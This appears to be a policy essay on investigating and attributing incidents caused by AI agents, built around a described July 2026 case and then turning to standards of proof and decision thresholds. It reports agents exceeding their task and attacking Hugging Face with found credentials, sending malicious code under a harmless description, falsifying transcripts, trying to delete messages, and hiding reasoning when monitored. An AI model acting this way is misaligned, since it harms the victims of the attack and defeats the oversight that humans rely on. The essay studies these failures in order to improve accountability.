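The most valuable result for attribution is that the researchers traced the choice of target to its source. On 9 July the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, thought it might be useful, and asked whether other agents had login credentials. Another agent found some the next day. The written instructions had set a hacking exercise with a different target. This is good evidence that no person selected Hugging Face, and much better evidence than a general finding that the model was prone to misbehave.

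The team could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. All 11 agents that METR's tools had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. METR suspected that some outside process had ended their runs. It does not suggest that anyone at OpenAI had noticed the attack and intervened, and OpenAI reports that it found evidence of its agents' role only on 20 July. In a dispute between states, investigators would need to establish early on why the agents stopped, because if an engineer had stopped them, someone knew about them earlier than the government admitted, whereas the end of a scheduled job would mean very little.

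### Weak points in the records

The agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. METR found only small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler changes. The message board may also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July agents had gained enough control over the underlying system to change or delete messages. METR thought this unlikely to have affected its findings because it saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed.

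The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent learned the time, and OpenAI supplied 20 exact times so that they could check the method. The estimates were good enough to show how the attack grew over several days, but such estimates might be too imprecise to show whether engineers tried to stop an agent ten minutes before or after a foreign government complained.

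Investigators may learn less from transcripts in future. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) pointed out that the company had described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", with signs that it concealed its reasoning when it knew someone was watching. An inquiry into such a model would have to rely more on what the agents did than on the reasons they gave. Their actions might show that an agent had chosen a target, but not whether it was following an instruction it had seen elsewhere.

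In October METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record and display AI behaviour as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. This adds to the case for depositing hashes of the records with an outside body, where neither the agents nor the officials who run them can alter the hashes.

### Using AI to investigate AI

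Nobody could have read all the material in the time available. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, the collection would have contained:

1,300 × 2 million = 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly 2 billion words

One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read the material. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were themselves too long and too hard to follow for the researchers to check thoroughly.

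The analysis agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. One missed a large part of the data when preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of the studied agents had sent Hugging Face malicious code with a harmless description, and the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved of the action.

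The team had used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for this work. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Even if the model was honest, a rival government would reject a finding that depended on it, as it would reject a chemical analysis from the suspect's own laboratory.

A body should use models from at least two developers with no stake in the case, preferably based in different countries. At least one should be an open model running on the body's own computers, so that no company could change it or cut off access during an investigation. Open models may be less capable, but investigators could still use one to check selected findings.

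Investigators would also need to know how often their tools miss things. They could have someone outside the team hide 50 invented human instructions in copies of the logs. If the tools found 45, the miss rate would be about 10%. Suppose the investigators had thought it equally likely that a real order existed or did not, and that any order would be in the logs. After a search that found nothing, the probability of an order would be:

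0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 1) ≈ 9%

This assumes that a real order would be as easy to spot as the invented ones, which is doubtful if a careful official wrote it. A second model might catch what the first missed, but models often make the same mistakes, so multiplying their miss rates would not justify a claim of near certainty.

People should still read a random sample of the transcripts in full, mainly to check how reliable the tools' summaries are. Random sampling would be a poor way to find a single order. If one transcript out of 1,300 contained the order, a team that read 100 at random would have an 8% chance of reading that transcript.

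### Whether to compel or persuade

The critics' basic complaint is that OpenAI decided what the outsiders could investigate. Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and provided only one week of data. He also pointed to nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers had found on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. METR's agreement excluded any wider pattern of incidents from its investigation, so METR could not report how these posts related to what it had examined.

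State attorneys general had already asked about earlier incidents. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) covered all materials on any in which an OpenAI model or agent had entered a computer system without authorisation. Members of Congress also asked for records, but a company can easily resist a letter. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained that OpenAI had answered his questions without releasing the logs he wanted.

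Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes. Airlines must preserve wreckage and records for the NTSB, which can also bring in outside experts. The AI body would investigate only incidents that met clear criteria, limit each investigation to the incident that prompted it, and protect some confidential information. Arnold and Llerena say that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the July incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

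Another argument for compulsion is that outsiders may never hear of an incident that stays inside a company. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary, argues that the July failures at OpenAI became known only because the agents had attacked another firm. OpenAI itself has since asked Congress to require written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

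METR's investigation supports the case for cooperation. OpenAI gave METR's team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and staff answered questions openly during a busy period. The team published on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed its role, which would be fast for an investigation that had to go to court for its evidence. Treating a company harshly might also discourage the next one from inviting investigators in. METR acknowledged that this concern, and its need for good relations with developers, had influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

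That admission is to METR's credit and is the best argument for giving investigators legal powers. Investigators who must be invited to the next case have a reason to go easy on the company in this one. But a subpoena would not necessarily produce the candour that METR found so useful, because witnesses who fear a lawsuit tend to say what their lawyers advise. American air safety law partly addresses this by barring the use of NTSB accident reports in civil suits for damages. Investigations of AI systems could have similar rules, with legal powers reserved for companies that refuse to help.

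A national investigator could give foreign experts access to evidence, although it would not solve the international problem, because it would belong to one of the governments in the dispute. Under the rules of international civil aviation, one country normally leads a crash investigation, and others with a connection to the aircraft can send representatives who see the evidence. If American law let experts from the countries an AI system had harmed take part in a similar way, they could use evidence that their own governments had no power to demand. China could do the same for incidents at its laboratories. This arrangement would work best for accidents at private companies and worst for a secret government programme.

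### The people an inquiry would need

The METR and Redwood team specialised in how AI models behave, and an attribution body would need such specialists to interpret agents' reasoning and design fair tests. It would also need several other kinds of expert, and the gaps in the July investigation suggest which ones.

Security specialists would have to reconstruct the intrusion from the machines themselves. METR relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some of the technical detail. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, but to assist its lawyers. In a contested case, someone independent of both the operator and the victim should do the reconstruction.

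People who have run large data centres could help answer questions such as why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July. They would know which systems start and stop jobs, who can send commands to those systems, and where records of a shutdown might survive. They could also recognise implausible answers. If an official claimed that retrieving certain records would take a week, an AI researcher might accept it, but an experienced operator would know that it should take an hour.

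The body would also need trained interviewers. The nine researchers METR spoke to mainly helped its team understand the agents and the data, but a loss-of-control inquiry would have to ask harder questions of managers and the people on duty. For example, according to OpenAI's report, around 26 May one of its internal teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand the significance of the agents' communications. Interviewers would ask who received the earlier observation and what they did with it, and would question people separately before they could agree on an account.

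Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that access is of limited use without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability would matter most in a dispute between states, where each side would want to run the tests itself.

### From outside logs to the model itself

Each increase in access would let investigators settle more questions, but would also expose more of the laboratory's secrets. The table is a proposed ranking of types of access, from least to most intrusive.

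| Access | What it could settle | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from victims and network operators | Whether AI agents probably carried out the attack, when, and from which servers | Who ran the agents and what their instructions were |
| Records chosen by the operator | Which model took part and how some of the agents reasoned | Whether the operator left out an order or a failed safeguard |
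| Complete transcripts and messages, with a test for gaps | Where the idea of attacking a target came from, and what the written instructions said | Spoken orders, earlier alterations, and what the staff knew |
| Direct access to the operator's systems and staff | Who removed safeguards, who noticed the problem, and whether stop commands failed | Whether the model would act this way without an order |
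| Running the model in isolation | How readily the model acts this way, and under which instructions | Whether somebody gave an order on this occasion |

Hugging Face had only its own logs when it announced the intrusion. METR's team first received records that OpenAI had chosen, and eventually nearly complete transcripts for the agreed dates. The team could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. Disabling the model was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments that might have shown what caused the behaviour.

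If investigators could run the model, they might give it the same task with slightly different instructions and see when it broke the rules. They would have to do this inside a sealed facility with harmless copies of the targets. If the model attacked a forbidden target without being ordered to, the government's claim of an accident would be more believable but not proven, because the government could have known about this tendency and exploited it.

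Failing to reproduce the behaviour would prove even less. Suppose that one agent in a thousand would start an attack unprompted. A laboratory that launched 20,000 agents should expect about 20 to do so. But if investigators ran the model 300 times, the chance of seeing no attack at all would be:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

Rare behaviour can have large effects. One agent started the main message board in July, and hundreds followed. Investigators would also need to run many agents together, since an agent that behaves well alone may act differently in a group. These tests would be expensive, and some models may detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual.

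The government could also have trained a model to carry out its intentions. If it had rewarded the model for attacking a particular country's networks, the agents might later do so with no order in the logs and no human approval. Tests might show that the model targets those networks more than others, but investigators would need the training data and reward rules to show why. METR's agreement did not cover training, and an international inquiry with the same limit could mistake a planned attack for an accident.

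### Evaluators who are already inside

Some AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their systems before anything goes wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access much like its own staff's.

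Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. The METR team has company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Sizov's Ukrainian-language report on the agreement (2026).

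OpenAI kept more control over the outside investigation of the July incident. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the report. Anthropic's terms look better for investigating an incident because they limit redactions and let the team follow a problem into parts of the company that nobody had listed beforehand.

The bank comparison makes Anthropic's scheme look stronger than it is. A bank cannot dismiss its regulator, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it evaluates, some of whom share a building and a social circle with its staff. Funding is also a problem, because although METR takes no payment for its assessments, Anthropic pays the consulting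 firm Accenture for similar work. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

Embedded evaluators could still help an attribution body a great deal. They would know what a laboratory's systems looked like before the incident, and could ask for records to be preserved within minutes of hearing about it. METR has tested monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new weaknesses, so its staff could tell investigators which records to distrust. But evaluators should give evidence rather than decide what happened, because those who had approved a laboratory's safeguards would have a conflict of interest in judging the cause of a later failure.

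### When the laboratory belongs to an army

Investigators at a military laboratory would lack several advantages that investigators had at OpenAI. The company had already admitted that the agents were its own, faced pressure from customers and Congress, and wanted credit for openness. A defence ministry might deny everything and treat an engineer who talked to investigators as a traitor.

The agents' behaviour would also be harder to interpret. If an army trains agents to break into foreign networks, a break-in is not evidence of a malfunction. OpenAI's agents were also hacking as part of a test, but Hugging Face was not one of their assigned targets. With a military system, investigators would have to find out which targets the commanders had approved, and those lists would be among the country's most closely guarded secrets.

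An army would therefore want to redact more than OpenAI did, including the instructions and targets. OpenAI removed details of its training methods and limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, but METR could still state that, apart from redactions its report mentioned, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. One compromise would be to let an expert from an uninvolved country read the army's redacted passages and report only whether any of them contradicted the finding. The army would have to trust that expert, and the accuser would have to accept a conclusion it could not check.

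Investigators also could not send military logs to a foreign company's data centre for analysis. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting METR's team process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to go through its full collection of 2.6 billion tokens in under seven minutes. If the investigators brought their own servers and could process one million tokens a minute, a single pass would take about 43 hours. METR made twelve passes, each to find a different kind of behaviour, which would take about three weeks at that speed. The army would probably insist on keeping or destroying the servers afterwards.

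Commanders might refuse to let outsiders run the model, since this would show rivals what it could do, but they might agree to a narrower demonstration. The army's own engineers could run the model in a sealed room against invented networks, some on its approved list and some not. Observers would learn only whether it went beyond the approved list and whether it stopped when told to. They would first need to confirm that the model and its settings were the same as on the night of the attack. If it went beyond the list and ignored the stop command, the army's claim of an accident would be more credible, though its commanders would have to admit to foreigners that they could not control one of their own weapons.

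## Choosing the standard of proof

Investigators who entered a laboratory, read every transcript and ran the model would still have some doubt about what had happened. The standard of proof sets how much doubt they can have and still report something as a fact. International bodies have chosen very different standards and have sometimes used the same name for different ones.

### Five standards in use

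UN inquiries have no fixed standard of proof. In its 2015 guidance, OHCHR told them to choose one and explain it in their reports. Inquiries do not decide guilt as courts do, so they do not need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The table lists standards from least to most demanding, with approximate meanings.

| Standard | Approximate meaning | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Reliable material tends to show that something happened or that a person was involved | Inquiries on Darfur (2004) and Guinea (2009) |
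| Reasonable grounds to believe | Reliable and consistent information would lead a sensible person to believe it | Commissions on Syria and North Korea; the IIT |
| Balance of probabilities | It is more likely than not | Commission on Libya (2011) |
| Clear and convincing evidence | It is much more likely than not | Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative remains | Criminal courts |

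An inquiry's standard of proof can be stricter than its label suggests. OHCHR lists the UN mission on Israel's 2010 interception of an aid flotilla under balance of probabilities, but the mission's members wrote that they had to feel "sure of their conclusions". English judges tell juries to be sure before they convict, so the mission may have applied something close to a criminal standard. "Reasonable grounds" is the most common standard. The OPCW says that international fact-finding bodies have "consistently adopted" it, but OHCHR's examples include inquiries that chose other standards.

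Some bodies have graded their findings. In 1993, the UN-sponsored truth commission for El Salvador rated its evidence on each case as "overwhelming", "substantial" or "sufficient", where "sufficient" meant that there was more evidence for the finding than against it. The JIM adopted the same three words for chemical attacks in Syria. In its last report, however, it departed from this scale and said it was "confident" that the Syrian government was responsible for the attack on Khan Shaykhun.

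In 2011, the IAEA said the bombed Syrian building was "very likely" a reactor, 15 years before it could establish that it was. Readers could not tell what probability the IAEA meant by this ordinary phrase, since American intelligence agencies use it for 80 to 95% and the UN's climate panel uses it for 90% or more.

### What the International Court of Justice requires

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, generally requires more proof for graver charges. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about mines in Albanian waters, Britain's main allegation was that Albania had laid the mines or connived with whoever did. The court found that "a charge of such exceptional gravity" required more certainty than the evidence provided. It held Albania responsible only for knowing about the mines and giving no warning. Even for that finding, it accepted inferences only if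 they left "no room for reasonable doubt".

In 2007 the court applied two standards of proof in one judgment. Bosnia had accused Serbia of committing genocide and of failing to prevent and punish it. Bosnia wanted the court to apply a civil standard, as in an ordinary treaty dispute, while Serbia wanted something close to a criminal one. The court required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide. It required "a high level of certainty", matched to the gravity of the charge, that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish it. The court found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had violated its duty to prevent it (Palassis 2017).

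Lawyers disagree about how many standards the court has. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that the court's many phrases may be different wordings of only three standards. *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (Bills, 2025) found that the court adjusts its standard to the gravity of the charge and to the political interests of the states before it. In cases about the use of force, the court has asked for "conclusive" or "convincing" evidence without saying how these differ. An AI attribution body should probably not borrow this vocabulary, because governments would argue about what it meant.

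The court's rule on inferences would cause an AI investigator even more trouble. The court infers genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if such intent is "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn". *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bosnia met this test only for the massacre at Srebrenica, and that neither state met it in a later case between Croatia and Serbia. *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ*, published by Opinio Juris in May 2026, argues that the court's approach was designed to make findings of genocide "institutionally rare".

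Six months later, on 19 November 2026, the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026). The majority was "fully convinced". The six dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain them. Lawyers are already debating whether the court has changed how it proves intent, the subject of EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026).

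In an AI case, investigators would also have to infer from a pattern that nobody had directed the agents. A secret order would nearly always remain a reasonable alternative explanation, so a body that followed the court's rule could almost never report a loss of control. It could still report that an official had ordered an attack if investigators found the order. A strict standard would therefore favour that finding before anyone had looked at the evidence.

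### For and against "reasonable grounds"

The best argument for a lower standard is that investigators cannot compel anyone to give them evidence. A court can reasonably demand near certainty because it can subpoena the evidence that would remove doubt. If an attribution body demanded near certainty, a government could block any finding by withholding its records.

A finding on reasonable grounds can also lead to proceedings with higher standards of proof. Aksenova and Bergsmo point out that the international courts for Rwanda, the former Yugoslavia, Lebanon and Cambodia all followed fact-finding missions and then gathered their own evidence. The IIIM draws on the work of the JIM and the IIT but builds its case files on Syria to the higher standards of criminal law. Its head says in *Statement by Mr. Robert Petit* that the IIIM has supported 251 investigations in 16 national jurisdictions.

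The Myanmar case followed this route. A UN fact-finding mission had reported in 2018 using the "reasonable grounds" standard, and The Gambia used its reports as a main source. CNI Myanmar's *Myanmar argues Gambia's statements do not meet evidentiary standards* (2026) recounts that Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, told the court that the reports and the statements behind them fell short of its evidentiary standard. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) devotes 24 paragraphs to the weight of third-party fact-finding. The judges also heard witnesses and considered other evidence. The court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, which the mission had called conservative eight years earlier.

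An inquiry that adopts a lower standard of proof can still work carefully. Whatever the standard, OHCHR advises investigators to aim for two further independent and reliable sources for each piece of information, though one may be enough if the original source is reliable.

But other people treat the findings as verdicts. The UN's news service reported the JIM's conclusions under the headline "Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons", without mentioning the standard of proof. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights after the IIT had made findings on the "reasonable grounds" standard, without waiting for a court to rule. Syria had refused to cooperate and had been given chances to respond, so this was not obviously unfair. Still, it shows that a preliminary finding can have lasting consequences, especially if no court ever takes up the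 case.

The "reasonable grounds" standard can also be met when the evidence has more than one reasonable explanation. In March 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court refused to include genocide in an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. Appeals judges ruled the next year that this test was too strict for a warrant, which requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. A second warrant in July 2010 included genocide.

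"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a sensible standard for an arrest, since a trial should follow. It could be dangerous in an AI emergency, because investigators might have reasonable grounds to believe that a laboratory had lost control of its agents, and also that its government had ordered the attack. Publishing only the first finding would be misleading. A body that uses this standard should therefore also report which explanation it thinks most likely and whether any other meets the standard.

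### Matching the threshold to the decision

OHCHR notes that an inquiry's standard of proof may depend on the information it can get. This is understandable, but governments cannot tell from such a standard whether the evidence is strong enough for what they are considering. They need a threshold that depends on what they would do with the finding and how much harm a mistake would cause.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to act on an alleged loss of control. C is the cost of acting if the allegation is false, M is the cost of holding back if it is true, and p is the probability that it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, while holding back has an expected cost of p × M. The government should act when the second is larger, which means when:

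p > C ÷ (C + M)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio makes C ten times M and gives a threshold of 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. Courts do not define their standards by percentages, but a criminal trial and an emergency need different standards because the relative harm of the two mistakes differs.

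An offer of help is cheap. Other governments might send engineers or share a method for detecting the agents. If nothing was wrong, they would have wasted some time and perhaps caused offence. If the agents really were spreading and nobody offered help, the damage could be far worse. With C:M at 1:9, the threshold is:

1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

Coercive measures, such as freezing a country's assets or cutting its networks off from the rest of the internet, could do great harm to people who had done nothing wrong. They could also start a wider conflict. Whether international law permits them is a separate question. If acting wrongly would be nine times as costly as wrongly holding back, the threshold is:

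9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90%

M should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If the offered help would work only half the time, M falls from 9 to 4.5, and the threshold for offering it rises to about 18%. Sanctions meant to make a government stop agents that it could not stop might prevent very little harm. The threshold could then approach 100%, so even certainty that the state had lost control might not justify them. An advantage of cutting the network connections is that it might work without the government's cooperation, though the agents could already have rented servers elsewhere.

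These ratios are invented, and governments would disagree about the real ones. A government whose hospitals had lost their payment systems would consider delay more harmful than a government on another continent would. The same government might also need several thresholds, since it could offer help and then consider sanctions a few days later. No single standard would suit all these decisions, so an attribution body can tell everyone how strong the evidence is and let each government apply its own threshold.

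Another reason not to copy the rule that graver charges need more proof is that the International Court of Justice usually judges events that are over, so it has good reason to concentrate on the harm of wrongly condemning a state. During a live emergency, a graver allegation would also make delay more harmful. If C and M both grew tenfold, the threshold would not change.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Investigators begin by thinking there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has lost control of its agents, which is the same as odds of 1 to 9. They then find traces on foreign networks that are five times likelier if there has been a loss of control than if there has not. They multiply the odds by five:

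1/9 × 5 = 5/9

5 ÷ (5 + 9) ≈ 36%

Next the laboratory hands over logs that appear to show agents ignoring stop commands. The investigators think they would see such logs with probability 0.8 if the loss of control was real and 0.08 if it was not. The logs are therefore ten times likelier if it was real:

5/9 × (0.8 ÷ 0.08) = 50/9

50 ÷ (50 + 9) ≈ 85%

But someone may have planted the logs. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this whatever the truth, and that a forger would make sure the logs pointed to a loss of control. The probability of seeing such logs is then:

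If the loss of control was real: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84

If it was not: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.264

The logs are now only about 3.2 times likelier if the loss of control was real, and the result is much lower:

5/9 × (0.84 ÷ 0.264) ≈ 1.77

1.77 ÷ (1.77 + 1) ≈ 64%

With the thresholds above, other governments should have offered help as soon as they saw the foreign traces, at 36%. They would not have had enough evidence for coercive measures at any stage, even if they had trusted the logs completely.

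Better custody of the logs would help the investigators more than stronger logs would. If the laboratory had deposited hashes of its logs with an outside body, and this cut the chance of planting from 20% to 2%, the original, less conclusive logs would bring the probability of a loss of control to about 82%. With a 20% chance of planting, the probability would reach only about 74%, even if genuine logs of this kind always appeared when control was lost and never otherwise.

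The risk that the logs were planted might also depend on what actually happened. A government that had ordered the attack would have a strong motive to forge evidence of an accident, while a government that had lost control would have no need to. If the chance of forgery was 40% in the first case and zero in the second, and there was no other explanation for the logs, they would raise the investigators' estimate of the probability that control was lost only from 36% to about 50%, which seems about right for evidence that comes from the suspect.

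The starting probability matters just as much. With the 20% risk of planting, the traces and logs together are about 16 times more likely if control was lost than if it was not. An ally of the laboratory's government that first put the probability of a loss of control at 1% would raise it to about 14%, while a rival that started at 30% would raise it to about 87%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. The body should therefore explain how strongly each piece of evidence favours one explanation over another, so that governments can apply the evidence to their own starting probabilities.

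Multiplying the figures is valid only if the traces and the logs are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. A forger who could plant the logs might also have left the foreign traces, in which case the second piece of evidence would add much less. Nobody has good data for any of these inputs, so a report that gave a figure of "64%" would look far more precise than it was. Investigators could do the arithmetic privately, with a range of assumptions, to find out which assumption their conclusion depends on. In this case it is the risk that evidence was planted, so they should spend the next day checking where the logs came from.

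### A grade for each part of the finding

The evidence for one part of a finding is often much stronger than for another. At Kafr Zeita, the IIT's evidence about the gas cylinder was by far the strongest. But it stated its conclusions about the cylinder, the helicopter and the unit in command on the same "reasonable grounds", so a reader of the summary could not tell that the evidence differed in strength.

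An AI attribution body could give each part its own grade. It might use "established" for a probability of at least 95%, "highly probable" for 80 to 95%, "probable" for 50 to 80% and "possible" for 10 to 50%. It would need a separate label, "not determined", for questions with too little evidence to grade. It would use "possible" only when investigators had positive evidence, since almost anything is possible in the ordinary sense.

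The table applies this proposal to the invented case in which a laboratory's agents disrupted payment networks abroad. It assumes that the laboratory's transcripts match the victims' logs and that nobody has seen hostile traffic for five days.

| Part of the finding | Grade | Main reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's agents entered the foreign networks | Established | The victims' logs match the transcripts | Proof that one forger had access to both |
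| They exceeded their written instructions | Highly probable | The instructions confined them to a copy of a network | Signs that someone rewrote the instructions later |
| Staff tried to stop them and failed | Highly probable | A foreign cloud company confirms when staff cancelled the passwords | Evidence that staff had deliberately left the agents another way in |
| Nobody directed them to these targets | Not determined | Eleven hours are missing from the access log | Recovered entries, or a credible witness |
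| Some agents are still running | Possible | They had rented servers that nobody has yet found | A search of the hosting companies |

The last column would help governments decide whether to wait. It would also show the suspect government what evidence could help its case, which might encourage some cooperation.

The 2007 genocide judgment offers some support for this approach, since the court set different levels of proof for different obligations and reached different results on them. The court decided in advance how much proof each claim needed, whereas investigators using the grades proposed here would report how much they had found.

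Separate grades also guard against an easy mistake in the overall conclusion. A loss of control requires several things to be true at once, so it can never be more probable than the least certain of them, and it is often less probable. If three parts had probabilities of 90%, 90% and 60%, and were independent of one another, the probability that all three were true would be:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 49%

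The finding as a whole would not be more likely than not, even though each part would be. In practice the parts would be linked, because evidence that staff had tried to stop the agents would also make a secret order less likely. Investigators should therefore estimate the overall probability directly and check it against the grades for each part, rather than simply multiply those grades together.

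### Would states pick the finding they like?

Graded findings would let each government quote only the part that suits it. In the invented case, the laboratory's government could announce that investigators had found no proof of an order, while its rival could announce that they had established who attacked the networks. Both statements would be accurate but misleading. A single verdict would be harder to quote selectively and easier for ministers and journalists to understand.

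But a single verdict would not stop governments from being selective. If the standard were low, the accused state could dismiss the verdict as unproven, much as Myanmar's counsel dismissed the fact-finding mission's reports. If it were high, the body would often report that it could not reach a finding, and the accused state would call that an acquittal. States can also make decisions based on qualified findings. The IAEA's board found Syria in non-compliance within weeks of the agency reporting that a destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor.

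The objection should still affect how the body writes. It could open every report with a short conclusion that states the main finding and the most important uncertainty in the same sentence. For the payment networks, it might write, "The laboratory's agents caused the failures and its staff could not stop them, but we do not know whether anyone chose the targets." The body should also fix the definitions of its grades before it has a case, so that nobody can accuse it of adjusting them to suit a suspect. If a government misquoted a finding, the body could publish a correction the same day.

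More worrying, investigators could use the grades to avoid trouble. A team under pressure from a powerful government could choose "probable" where the evidence supported "highly probable", and few outsiders would notice. If the team could give only a yes-or-no verdict, it would have to find against the government or openly decline to. One remedy is to make the team explain in writing why it did not choose the next grade up or down. A reviewer who had not worked on the case could then grade the evidence independently, and the report could disclose any difference between the two grades.

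## Reporting in time, and what states do with the finding

Even a carefully graded finding comes too late if governments have already had to act. The IIT published its five reports on Syria from three to more than nine years after the attacks. The IIT could not take up a case until the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed the attack, so the table shows that wait separately.

| Case | Event | Report | Event to report | Wait for the Fact-Finding Mission |
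|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta (UN mission) | August 2013 | September 2013 | 26 days | None |
| Hugging Face (METR) | July 2026 | August 2026 | 46 days | None |
| Ltamenah (IIT) | March 2017 | April 2020 | 3.0 years | 1.2 years |
| Saraqib (IIT) | February 2018 | April 2021 | 3.2 years | 0.3 years |
| Douma (IIT) | April 2018 | January 2023 | 4.8 years | 0.9 years |
| Marea (IIT) | September 2015 | February 2024 | 8.5 years | 6.4 years |
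| Kafr Zeita (IIT) | October 2016 | January 2026 | 9.3 years | 5.3 years |
| Syrian reactor, "very likely" (IAEA) | September 2007 | May 2011 | 3.7 years | None |
| Syrian reactor, established (IAEA) | September 2007 | September 2026 | 19 years | None |

The two fastest investigations did not have to name a culprit. The UN mission had no mandate to do so, and OpenAI had already admitted the agents were its own.

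In the two slowest IIT cases, most of the delay came before the team started work. Islamic State fighters shelled Marea with sulphur mustard in 2015. After the Fact-Finding Mission confirmed the attack, another year passed before the IIT began its investigation, which then took only 13 months, according to OPCW (2024). At Ltamenah, the problem was that the OPCW had no mandate to name the attacker. The mission had confirmed all three attacks there by 13 June 2018, two weeks before anyone at the OPCW had that authority. The IIT then took another year to begin work and ten months to report.

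The effect of refused access is harder to measure, because investigators kept working from abroad. Refused access explains much of the delay over the reactor. Although the attackers at Marea were Syria's enemies, Syria also ignored the IIT's first request for help with that case and later sent a reply that answered none of the team's questions. But access does not guarantee speed. The Kafr Zeita investigation took 22 months, including ten after Syria's new president had promised full cooperation.

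An AI body could avoid much of this delay if it had the authority and staff to begin attribution as soon as its technical group confirmed that an AI agent was probably involved.

### Ghouta, August 2013

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs around Damascus. UN chemical weapons inspectors were already in the city, but it had taken them five months to get there.

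UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had created the inspectors' mission on 21 March 2013, after Syria asked him to investigate an alleged attack at Khan al-Asal. France and Britain reported attacks elsewhere, and the UN told Syria that it had to consider every credible allegation. An advance team spent five weeks in Cyprus waiting for an agreement. The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August with permission to stay for 14 days, according to the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013).

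After the Ghouta attack, Ban told the inspectors to investigate it first. On 25 August the UN and Syria agreed on visits, and the fighting stopped for five hours a day from 26 to 29 August. A sniper fired on their convoy on the first day. According to United Nations (2013), the inspectors spent two hours in the suburb of Moadamiyah and five and a half in Zamalka and Ein Tarma.

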